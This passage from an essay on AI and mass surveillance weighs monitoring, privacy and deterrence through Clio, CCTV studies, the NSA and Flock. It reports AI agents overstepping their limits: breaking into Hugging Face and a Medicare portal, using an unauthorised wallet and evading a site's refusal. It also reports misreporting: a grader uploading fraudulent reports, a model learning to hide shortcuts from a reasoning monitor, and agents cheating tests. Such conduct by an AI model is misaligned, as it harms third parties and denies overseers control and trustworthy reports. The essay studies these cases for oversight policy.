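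None of the measures covers agents that people download and run privately. Cloud companies could notice very large deployments on their own machines, but they could not detect a single agent running on someone's laptop.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that software can record its own activity automatically, so an agent's actions may in some ways be easier to follow than a human employee's. But it also finds that visibility remains limited, partly because agents work too fast and in too many places for traditional monitoring. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) had already urged governments to support standards for identifiers.

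### Clio, which summarises conversations for staff

Monitoring one conversation at a time can miss a pattern spread across many, but no staff could read the millions of messages users send each day. *Clio*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), describes a system that uses AI models to find such patterns and shows staff only summaries. It works in five steps.

1. A model summarises each conversation's topic, leaving out private information. Software also records simple facts, such as the number of turns.
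2. Software converts the topic summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings have similar numbers, and sorts the conversations into groups.
3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and description for it, again without private details.
4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy. An analyst can start at "writing assistance" and work down to help with writing a dark comedy.
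5. Analysts explore the groups on a kind of map, which they can colour by language or by how worrying the conversations seem.

Clio also discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes groups that still reveal something private.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the final descriptions contained no private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a billion would cost roughly $490,000 at the same rate.

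The privacy result comes from Anthropic's own test and is not a mathematical guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues say that differential privacy is difficult to apply to written descriptions. Other researchers have since studied how to extract private information from Clio's summaries (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026). In Trask and colleagues' terms, Clio is meant to provide output privacy but lacks input privacy, because Anthropic's computers still process the original conversations.

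When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it removes some of the privacy protections. It keeps small groups of conversations, skips the final privacy check and can link results to individual accounts. A few authorised staff may then read the suspicious conversations. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Catching them required the ability to identify users, which the research version of Clio deliberately lacks.

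Clio has also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's other detectors. They wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, possibly because CVs contain so many personal details, and conversations about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. They also often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group where users asked for an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

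Clio could help find a thousand agents doing the same odd thing, but it would probably overlook one person planning an attack. Tamkin and colleagues say that it can't find a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't determine what a user intends or see what happens after the conversation ends.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some internal data and private code. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test under reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems. Agents stuck on these problems looked for answers elsewhere and shared what they found on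 a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems.

The company had several chances to notice sooner. OpenAI's technical report and its public summary give this sequence:

- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission. The leaders handling a related security problem in July didn't realise how significant the messages were.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the test and the message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
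- On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that an internal system had been under an intruder's control. They repaired it, and testing resumed two days later.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate again. The next day the two companies compared evidence and found the same stolen credentials in both cases.

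OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't run it on these tests. It now estimates that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The software may do less well on future incidents, since OpenAI improved it with hindsight about this one. The June alert also shows that a warning doesn't help if the person who receives it doesn't understand it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

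In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. The company has since extended that monitoring to all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards.

### Nineteen cases and a Medicare portal

OpenAI began publishing reports on its agents' misconduct in September. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a policy covering unauthorised actions, attempts to escape oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

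An agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused its request. In its written reasoning, the agent repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical, but the AI model that graded its work didn't consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. On 26 June, another agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it, and OpenAI found out in September. In October, a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. Unreliable AI graders are a problem for any plan in which AIs do most of the watching, including Brin's.

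The most politically damaging incident was in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline using documents the government released to parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one public body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach a week after that.

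OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that, as far as officials knew, the agent had not reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). A faster or more destructive agent could have done far more harm in that time.

A company that looks harder for misconduct and publishes more will appear to have more incidents, so these cases don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than anyone else's. Privacy International points to similar behaviour by agents at Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and in British government tests.

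### What public logs or private proofs would have changed

Identifiers would probably have done little to prevent either breach. They work when an agent sends its requests through a channel where the company labels them. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents got out through routes OpenAI hadn't approved and used other people's credentials, so they would have looked like ordinary users.

Public logs might have helped more. Outsiders could have seen the message board in May and asked what it was for, and Hugging Face could have searched the logs for its own name. But the same logs would have shown everyone how to break into several companies' systems before the companies could fix them. OpenAI could have withheld the dangerous parts, but the public would have depended on OpenAI to recognise them, and in June its staff hadn't recognised how serious the activity was. The logs would also have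 been enormous. If outsiders had needed to search billions of runs, they might not have found the Medicare breach any sooner than OpenAI did.

The case for opening the records is stronger after the security holes are closed. In July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and wanted the details released for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already promised to publish a technical report once its review was complete, but had given no date. The report appeared on 26 August, five weeks after the company admitted its part in the breach. Publishing weeks later can help other companies protect themselves, but it can't stop the original incident.

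Private proofs could have revealed the gap in monitoring without revealing the tests themselves. If a rule had required OpenAI to monitor every internal test, attestation might have shown an auditor which tests ran with the monitor loaded. The auditor would also have needed assurance that the list of tests was complete, which is as hard to establish for tests as for chips. Even with a complete list, the proof would have shown only that some tests ran without the monitor. It wouldn't have shown that the agents were misbehaving, and it couldn't have made the staff on call in June stop the test.

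In the Australian case, officials could have used hashes of the logs to check that nobody had edited the evidence, but they would still have had to wait for OpenAI to find the breach and tell them. A legal deadline for notifying victims, with a named person to notify, might have saved most of the last 29 days, and it requires neither strategy.

### A million false alarms

Better monitoring would also produce more alerts, and when the danger is rare, nearly all of them will be false. Suppose people hold a billion sessions with AI models and agents, and 100 of these are dangerous. A detector that catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would raise 99 true alerts and about a million false ones. The figures are invented, and the detector is better than the ones Clio was used to check.

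| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous sessions | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless sessions | About 1,000,000 | About 999,000,000 |

Only about one alert in 10,000 is real. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, checking them all would take about 83 years of full-time work. If the billion sessions all took place in one day, the company would need more than 20,000 reviewers to keep up.

Catching every dangerous session would hardly change this, since it would add only one real alert. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in ten million, a rate 10,000 times lower than in the example. A company can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but it will usually miss more real cases.

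False alerts are a much smaller problem where misconduct is common or there are few things to check. If one session in 1,000 involved an agent exceeding its instructions, the same detector would produce about 990,000 true alerts and 999,000 false ones, so roughly half would be right. If inspectors used an equally accurate detector to check 500 data centres for undeclared training runs, they would expect one false alarm in every two rounds of checks. False alerts are therefore the biggest problem when looking for people preparing attacks, because such people are rare, yet catching them is the main reason people give for watching everyone.

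Under the openness strategy, false alarms would expose people to public accusations. Making all the sessions visible would let volunteers share the work of checking them, but it would also let strangers read a million harmless sessions that a machine had labelled dangerous. Different groups would run detectors that make different mistakes, so a person whose session passed one group's detector might still have to answer an accusation from another group.

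The privacy strategy can keep the other 999 million sessions closed by having a filter inside an enclave read every session and report only the flagged ones. But human reviewers would still see a million harmless sessions, so the promise of privacy would fail for one session in every thousand. An alert from Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog justifies opening a bag because the dog is almost always right, whereas nearly all of this filter's flags would be false alarms.

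The harm from false alarms depends on what an alert triggers. If the filter only refuses to answer, a million people don't get an answer and perhaps rephrase the question. If an alert pauses an agent until its owner confirms an action, most owners lose a few minutes. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is reasonable for its own tests because stopping a test by mistake does little harm. Sending the police to a million homes would be intolerable and would leave them no time for the 99 dangerous cases.

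A second check can reduce the number of alerts before anybody opens a conversation. If another detector were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 real alerts and 1,000 false ones would remain, which people could review in a few weeks. But two models that read the same conversation will tend to make the same mistakes, such as treating a farmer's question about cattle disease as a question about weapons. Other kinds of evidence, such as the person's purchases, would be more independent. Using such evidence, however, means linking a private conversation to a name and a bank account, which the privacy strategy tries to prevent.

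## Whether being watched deters

A monitoring system could be useful even if it seldom caught anyone, provided that its existence deterred people from doing harm. Deterrence is different from the other benefits of watching. If a shop has a camera above the till, a thief may notice it and leave, which is deterrence. A guard watching the screen may stop the thief at the door, which is detection in time to intervene. Or the police may use the recording to identify the thief a week later, which leads to punishment.

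The benefits of surveillance have different requirements. A camera can deter a thief who merely believes it works, so a dummy might be enough. Stopping a theft in progress requires an attentive guard, but the camera can be hidden. Punishing the thief requires a clear recording, and by then the money is gone. A shop can survive that loss, but a conviction would do little to repair the harm from an engineered pandemic, so a security plan for catastrophes has to rely on deterrence or on intervening in time.

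### When a threat is enough

In the simplest model, a person weighs what they would gain from an act against the punishment they expect. If *p* is the chance of being caught, *L* the penalty and *G* the gain, the threat deters them when

*p* × *L* > *G*.

Suppose a builder can save £200 by dumping rubble in a field, and the fine is £1,000. The fine deters the builder if they think the chance of being caught is above 20%. If they think it is only 10%, the council could raise the perceived chance above 20% or the fine above £2,000, and in the model the two are equally good. Durlauf and Nagin also multiply the chance of being caught by the penalty, with *L* as the length of a prison sentence, to work out how a government should divide its effort between police and prisons.

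*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a US National Institute of Justice summary of a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin later made the claim more precise in *Deterrence*, arguing that the certainty of being caught by the police deters people more than the severity of anything that follows.

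One possible reason is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose someone gives each year of a sentence 20% less weight than the year before. A ten-year sentence then feels like about 4.5 years and a twenty-year sentence like about 4.9, so doubling the sentence adds only 11% to the threat, while doubling the chance of being caught doubles the threat. Monitoring can therefore strengthen deterrence by raising *p*, the offender's own estimate of the chance of being caught, but a system that nobody knows about leaves *p* unchanged.

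The model gives a bleak answer for someone who doesn't fear punishment. If an attacker expects to die, *L* is close to zero, and even certain identification won't outweigh the gain. Such a person may still care about failing, though. Suppose they value a successful attack at 100 points, preparing it costs them 20 points of effort, and the police have a chance *q* of stopping it beforehand. They will go ahead if

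(1 − *q*) × 100 > 20,

which means that *q* has to be above 80% to put them off. Evidence that would convict them later adds nothing to *q*. Only the power to intervene counts, so with attackers like this, deterrence is a by-product of being good at stopping attacks.

### What cameras do to crime

The largest body of evidence on watching people concerns street cameras. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 studies from 40 years of research. Each study measured crime before and after cameras were installed, both in the area that got them and in a comparison area. On average, cameras reduced crime by 13%, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. That reduction is useful, but far smaller than the seventyfold fall that Brin reported for King's Lynn.

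The average hides large differences between places and crimes, which the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* sets out for British police forces.

| Setting or crime | Change with cameras | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Car parks | 37% less crime | 8 |
| Residential areas | 12% less crime | 16 |
| Town and city centres | No significant change | 33 |
| Drug crime | 20% less | 6 |
| Vehicle crime | 14% less | 23 |
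| Property crime | 14% less | 22 |
| Violent crime | No significant change | 29 |
| Disorder | No significant change | 6 |

This pattern fits the deterrence model fairly well. A car thief can weigh the risk of being caught in a car park and choose another evening, while someone throwing a punch outside a pub probably isn't thinking about that risk. Cameras may still help the police after a fight. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice describes earlier research that found cameras didn't prevent violent crime but seemed to help detect it.

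Video surveillance pushed less crime into other areas than critics feared. *Video Surveillance of Public Places*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that only six of the 50 studies that looked for such displacement found any, and that 15 found crime also fell nearby.

Cameras that someone actively monitored reduced crime significantly, but cameras that only recorded did not. This may be the most relevant result for AI, because a log that nobody reads is more like a camera that only records. Storing more of what agents do may therefore deter very little unless the agents' owners expect someone to look.

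The research organisation 3ie, which appraises reviews of this kind, has low confidence in the one by Piza and colleagues. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a smaller review from 2017, which included only randomised and natural experiments. Its seven studies found that crime fell by 24% to 28% in public streets and some underground stations, but did not change in parking facilities. Piza and colleagues found nearly the reverse. The evidence seems good enough to say that cameras often reduce crime somewhat, but not to predict where.

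Newer work hasn't changed the findings much. The Youth Endowment Fund's *CCTV Technical Report* (2023), on violence among young people, relies mainly on the 2019 review. It adds that the benefits of camera schemes varied and were sometimes worth less than their cost. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2025) followed up a large scheme in Newark, New Jersey, because most studies are too short to show whether a reduction lasts.

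### A DNA register and a police force with cameras

A DNA database makes people easier to identify if they leave traces at a crime scene, without monitoring them. Denmark registers everyone charged with a crime that carries at least 18 months in prison, as Doleac explains in Brookings' *DNA databases deter crime without filling prisons*. Anker, Doleac and Landersø (2021), in *The effects of DNA databases on the deterrence and detection of offenders*, used a large expansion of the database to study registration and found that it cut reoffending within the following year by up to 42%. They estimate that raising the chance of detection by 1% reduces crime by more than 2%.

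Official records include only the crimes that the police solve, so better detection makes the records understate deterrence. Suppose a group of offenders commits 50 crimes a year and the police solve 20% of them, so the records include ten. After registration, the police solve 24%, and the records include six. Six is 24% of 25, so the true number of crimes has halved, although the recorded number fell by only 40%.

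Anker and colleagues found that registered offenders were also more likely to get a job, enrol in education and live in a stable family. Taking more care not to leave DNA could have reduced recorded crime without reducing actual crime, but it would not explain these other changes.

This favors the privacy strategy because a DNA profile contains little information. Doleac compares it to a Social Security number and thinks it intrudes on privacy far less than street cameras or GPS tracking. The comparison holds only if the state keeps the profile and not the sample, which contains far more information. For AI, the nearest equivalent is an agent identifier that nobody reads until something goes wrong. Owners might supervise an agent better if they know investigators could trace it to them, though the Danish study concerns people who had already faced criminal charges and may have been unusually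 aware of the risk of being identified.

Watching the police has had less effect. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the police in Washington, DC, to randomly assign cameras to 1,189 officers and no cameras to another 1,035. They tracked both groups for at least seven months. Officers mostly complied with their assignments, and those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others.

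The cameras made no detectable difference. The best estimate was an increase of 74 use-of-force incidents a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. Complaints from the public rose by 57 per 1,000 officers, also within the range of chance.

Yokum and colleagues tested several explanations for the lack of an effect. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden an effect, but neither group's behaviour changed when the cameras arrived. Passers-by with phones might already have been restraining the police, but the cameras had no effect at night either, when fewer people are filming. Washington might be unusual. Earlier trials in Britain and the United States had found that cameras reduced the use of force in some places and increased it in others.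 *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* found at least 30 evaluations over six or seven years.

The result challenges Brin's expectation that visibility will restrain the powerful. His defenders could answer that the footage belonged to the police rather than the public, but that concedes that recording alone isn't enough. In the model, a camera raises *p* only if somebody is likely to look at the footage, and *L* stays small if the department seldom punishes its own officers. Erik Crespo's recording of his interrogation mattered because a defence lawyer could use it in court.

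### What bulk telephone records contributed

Street and body cameras deal with common offences. The nearest thing to a test of mass monitoring against rare and serious ones is the US government's collection of phone records. Under an order that a special court renewed about every 90 days, the National Security Agency collected records of an enormous number of calls. The records showed which numbers were in contact and when, but not what anyone said. According to *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014), the aim was to identify communications among known and unknown terrorism suspects, especially inside the United States.

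The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the executive branch, examined the programme and received classified briefings about it. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in February 2014 (Medine, 2014, *Statement of David Medine*). The Board could not identify any case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It also reviewed a handful of investigations in detail and found none in which the programme had directly helped to discover a previously unknown plot (Free Government Information). The Board recommended ending the programme, although two members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented.

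A review group appointed by the president had reached a similar view a month earlier. It thought investigators could have obtained the useful information in time with ordinary, targeted orders.

These findings are about detection and provide almost no evidence about deterrence. The programme was secret until a leak in 2013, so the people it might have deterred didn't know about it. Once they knew, they could avoid the telephone. A government that wants to deter attackers has to tell them they are being watched, but this also helps them hide.

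Supporters of mass monitoring could rightly point out that call records contain much less information than the video and sound from Bostrom's freedom tags, and that today's AI could find patterns that analysts missed. But a lack of data doesn't fully explain the failure. Investigators usually had a suspect already and could request that person's records. Collecting everyone else's would have helped only if it had led to new suspects. Finding a rare attacker this way would also have meant sorting a few real leads from many false ones.

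### Rare attacks, companies and states

Car crime is common enough for researchers to measure the effect of cameras on it, but catastrophic attacks are too rare. If cameras prevented 13% of some kind of attack, an ordinary statistical test would need about 440 attacks in places without cameras, and an equal number of similar places with cameras, to distinguish the effect from chance. At one attack per decade, that would take more than 4,000 years. People who claim that mass surveillance would or wouldn't deter such attacks are therefore reasoning from other cases.

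Surveillance would also have to deter catastrophic attacks far more reliably than it deters ordinary crime. A 13% reduction in car thefts is a good result for a town, but the same reduction in attacks that could each kill millions would leave the world in nearly as much danger as before. Studies of street crime measure how typical offenders respond, while the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual are by definition very unusual. The lack of any clear effect on violence is another reason for caution, although planning an attack for months is very different from starting a fight.

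Companies fit the model better than street offenders. They have lawyers and accountants to estimate *p* and *L*, and they usually expect to still be in business when a fine is due. Suppose a company could save $20 million a year by not monitoring its agents, which would create a 10% chance of a serious incident. If a regulator would trace half of such incidents to the company, the expected penalty is 5% of the fine, so the fine has to exceed $400 million to deter the company. If the regulator would trace all of them, the fine only has to exceed $200 million. A start-up with $10 million in the bank can't pay either amount, so the regulator has to inspect small companies' monitoring before an incident happens.

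The gain can also be so large that no fine would deter a company. A company that believes an undeclared training run would give it control of a trillion-dollar market might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 billion. Individual managers have less to gain and could go to prison, which may make them easier to deter than their employer. A large run also takes time, and the chance of discovery grows each month. If inspectors or whistleblowers have a 5% chance of exposing it in any month, they have a 46% chance of doing so within a year, perhaps before the company has a finished model. So monitoring can both deter undeclared training runs and interrupt them, which it can rarely do with a lone attacker.

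No police force can arrest a state that cheats on a treaty, so the penalty is whatever its rivals do in response, such as ending the treaty or racing ahead themselves. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, the threat of such a response can keep a state from cheating if inspectors see enough. But a government may doubt that its rivals would carry out a threat that also hurts them, and a leader who expects to win the race before anyone can respond has little reason to fear being caught. We can't tell from research on burglars how a particular government would judge those odds.

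### Whether an AI agent can be deterred

Deterrence requires someone to know about a threat, care about it and change their plans. An AI agent can read that its owner is watching. It is much less clear what would count as a penalty, since an agent has no money or liberty to lose, and its owner can replace it with another copy a second later.

Developers penalise models during training, but this works differently from a threat. When a model scores badly, training adjusts its weights so that it becomes less likely to repeat whatever lowered the score. However, a shortcut lowers the score only if the grader detects it. Suppose a shortcut earns a model 10 points and the grader deducts 20 if it detects the shortcut. If the model mentions the shortcut in its written reasoning, the grader detects it 90% of the time, and the average score is 10 − 18 = −8. If the model doesn't mention it, the grader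 detects it 10% of the time, and the average score is 10 − 2 = +8. Training would then favour taking the shortcut without mentioning it over both taking it openly and failing honestly, which scores 0.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports a similar result from a small training run that was not part of any product. The run had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the answers. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

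Suppose the model originally took 100 shortcuts, 11 of them silently. If the total rose by the same 26%, the model would end up taking 126, about 46 of them silently, so a reader of its reasoning would miss roughly four times as many. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

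*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy helps but may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models learned to conceal their intentions even though the penalty applied only to their final actions.

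Vaid's own experiments come closer to testing deterrence, because the models' weights stayed fixed and only the information they saw changed. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Its instructions were not to cheat the tests and to report any task it couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

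In one experiment, Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the teammate had been penalised. Cheating fell from 96% to 68%. The penalty may have deterred some agents, much as seeing a colleague punished may deter people, or the agents may have responded to the news that cheating was not acceptable after all. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the line reported the reversal and the penalty together.

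A reminder without a threat sometimes worked better. When the record showed that a teammate had cheated but not whether the system had accepted the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, only 18 did. But the warning had to come early. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. These agents seem to have been guided more by evidence of what was allowed than by their chance of being caught.

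Differences between models mattered more than any of this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But an earlier study cited by Vaid found that an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so these results don't show that one company's models are always better behaved. Still, a developer who can train a model not to cheat has much less need to deter it.

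An owner can also replace an agent with a copy that remembers nothing, which no state can do to a citizen. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Deleting the conversation therefore removed most of the extra cheating, as a punishment would be meant to do. The person most worth deterring is therefore the owner, who decides whether to check the agent's work and when to replace it.

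Vaid's results also show that making agents' records public, which is meant to discourage misconduct, can spread it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record cheated too. They had learned from the record a method that worked. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them spreading. If it does, people could inspect the full log while other agents saw only an edited one.

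## Abuse of the power to monitor

A system that watches for attackers also gives the people who run it power over everyone else. An official can use it to spy on a former partner, or a government can use it against its opponents. The authorities may gradually extend it to purposes that nobody agreed to, and thieves may steal the data it collects. A remedy for one of these abuses may do nothing about another. For example, a rule that stops a police officer from looking up his ex-wife won't protect the opponents of a government that can change the rule.

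### Officials with private motives

A letter to Congress from the NSA's inspector general (2013) lists 12 cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003, including those of the analysts who looked up their partners. One employee had his foreign girlfriend's phone monitored for about a month to find out whether she was involved with local officials. Another entered a foreign number she had found in her husband's phone, and the system recorded her husband's calls. A member of the military searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practise.

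Twelve cases in a decade is very few, but the way they were discovered suggests there were others. Audits of search records caught only four. Three came out through lie-detector tests or the interviews around them. One employee confessed without a test, another confessed during an investigation into something else, and one was caught because a woman suspected that her lover was listening to her calls. The letter doesn't explain how the agencies discovered the other two. An audit caught the search for the ex-girlfriend's emails within four days, but an employee who looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 didn't disclose it until 2011. Seven of the 12 resigned or retired before anyone could discipline them, and the letter mentions no criminal charges.

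Local police now have a similar power. Flock sells roadside cameras that use AI to read number plates, and officers can search the records without a warrant. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

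One was a police chief in Georgia. Search records show that he looked up his former girlfriend's car and her teenage daughter's about 600 times. The woman bought a hidden-camera detector and took her car to a mechanic three times to look for a tracker before he told her he was using Flock. He died before his trial.

Flock has about 140,000 active users, so the 46 cases are about one user in 3,000. The real share is probably higher. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, which lists cases up to November 2026, says its count is almost certainly too low. Officers often give vague or false reasons for their searches. One in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, which would have put the wrong name in the log.

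The cameras also do a lot of good. Police credited Flock with helping them find the man suspected of the December 2025 shooting at Brown University, and the company claims to help solve hundreds of thousands of crimes a year, according to The Marshall Project (2026). Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, considers some misuse acceptable in exchange for these benefits. But there is no need to accept so much misuse if simple safeguards would prevent much of it and preserve most of the benefits. Privacy advocates suggest requiring a criminal case number for every search. A former police commander told the Post that rules which significantly limit the technology could discourage police from using it at all, but entering a case number seems a small burden for an officer working on a case.

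### Leaders, new purposes and thieves

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran secret operations known as COINTELPRO against groups it considered subversive, including communists, civil rights organisations, opponents of the Vietnam War and the Ku Klux Klan. In 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church reported that the FBI had approved more than 2,000 of these operations. Agents spread false rumours, tried to get people fired and set members of the same group against one another. In November 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself.

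The agents were mostly doing what their superiors wanted. An audit for employees breaking the rules would have found little wrong, so the safeguards that caught some NSA analysts would have been useless.

The extension of monitoring to new purposes is harder to notice, because each step can be reasonable. Flock began in 2017, when Langley hung an Android phone in a rainproof box to protect his Atlanta neighbourhood from smash-and-grab thefts. By August 2026 the company had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, recording 20 billion plate scans a month. It also sells drones and devices that detect sounds. Officers can now search for a car by its appearance, or ask for an alert whenever a particular car passes a camera, and police forces can share their records across state lines. Because each town decided only whether to put up its own cameras, a network that can follow a car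 from one state to another was built without any town deciding whether the country should have one.

Stolen monitoring data can do harm even if the people who collected it did nothing wrong. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. About 1.8 million of them had never applied for a security clearance, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. The hackers also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who can't change them as they could a password. Much of the stolen information would be very useful to a blackmailer, because the government had gathered it to find out who might be vulnerable to blackmail.

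### What being watched does to everyone else

Surveillance may also harm people whom nobody singles out. The best evidence of lasting harm comes from East Germany, where about 1% of the population secretly informed for the Stasi, the state security ministry, in the 1980s. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) studied whether people in more heavily spied-on counties still trusted others less after reunification.

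The Stasi might have recruited more informers in places that were already troubled, so a simple comparison could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The central government in East Berlin made nearly all political decisions, but each district's Stasi office ran its own surveillance, so the number of informers could change sharply at a border while little else changed. They also predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district, to reduce the influence of the county's own peculiarities.

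They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to a little over a third of the average, reduced trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. It also lowered monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effect on trust was small for any one person, but it lasted for years after the Stasi was gone.

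The main doubt is whether the counties were alike apart from the spying. Officials drew the district borders partly to group certain industries together, though Lichter and colleagues describe the process as chaotic and say it rarely achieved its economic aims. It is also unclear how far the result applies to surveillance by machines. A Stasi informer was often a friend or colleague, so learning about informers gave people a reason to distrust one another. A camera might damage trust in the government but not in neighbours.

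Fear of being watched can also change what people read. In a 2016 law journal article, Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs, over 32 months. In June 2013, about halfway through, newspapers began publishing documents on NSA surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden. Views of the articles fell immediately by roughly 25% to 30%, depending on how Penney treated the article on Hamas, which had a huge number of readers during two wars in Gaza. Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks than before.

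This probably overstates the effect of the news. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% at the same time, so surveillance could account for around 10 percentage points of the drop. There was no true control group, since the news could reach everybody. It is even less certain that the effect lasted. Monthly views went from rising to falling when the Hamas article was excluded, but the trend didn't change significantly when it was included. Penney also cites a study of Google searches that found a drop of only 5% for sensitive terms, and another in which people's new habits faded quickly.

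Even a small effect of this kind is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter attackers by watching everyone. Surveillance can deter attackers only if they know about it, but students reading about terrorism for an essay know about it too, and they far outnumber terrorists.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

A government that fears its own people may monitor them in order to discourage lawful behaviour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest in China with 28,023 contracts in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. It found that places bought more of this technology in the three months after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest led to an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases.

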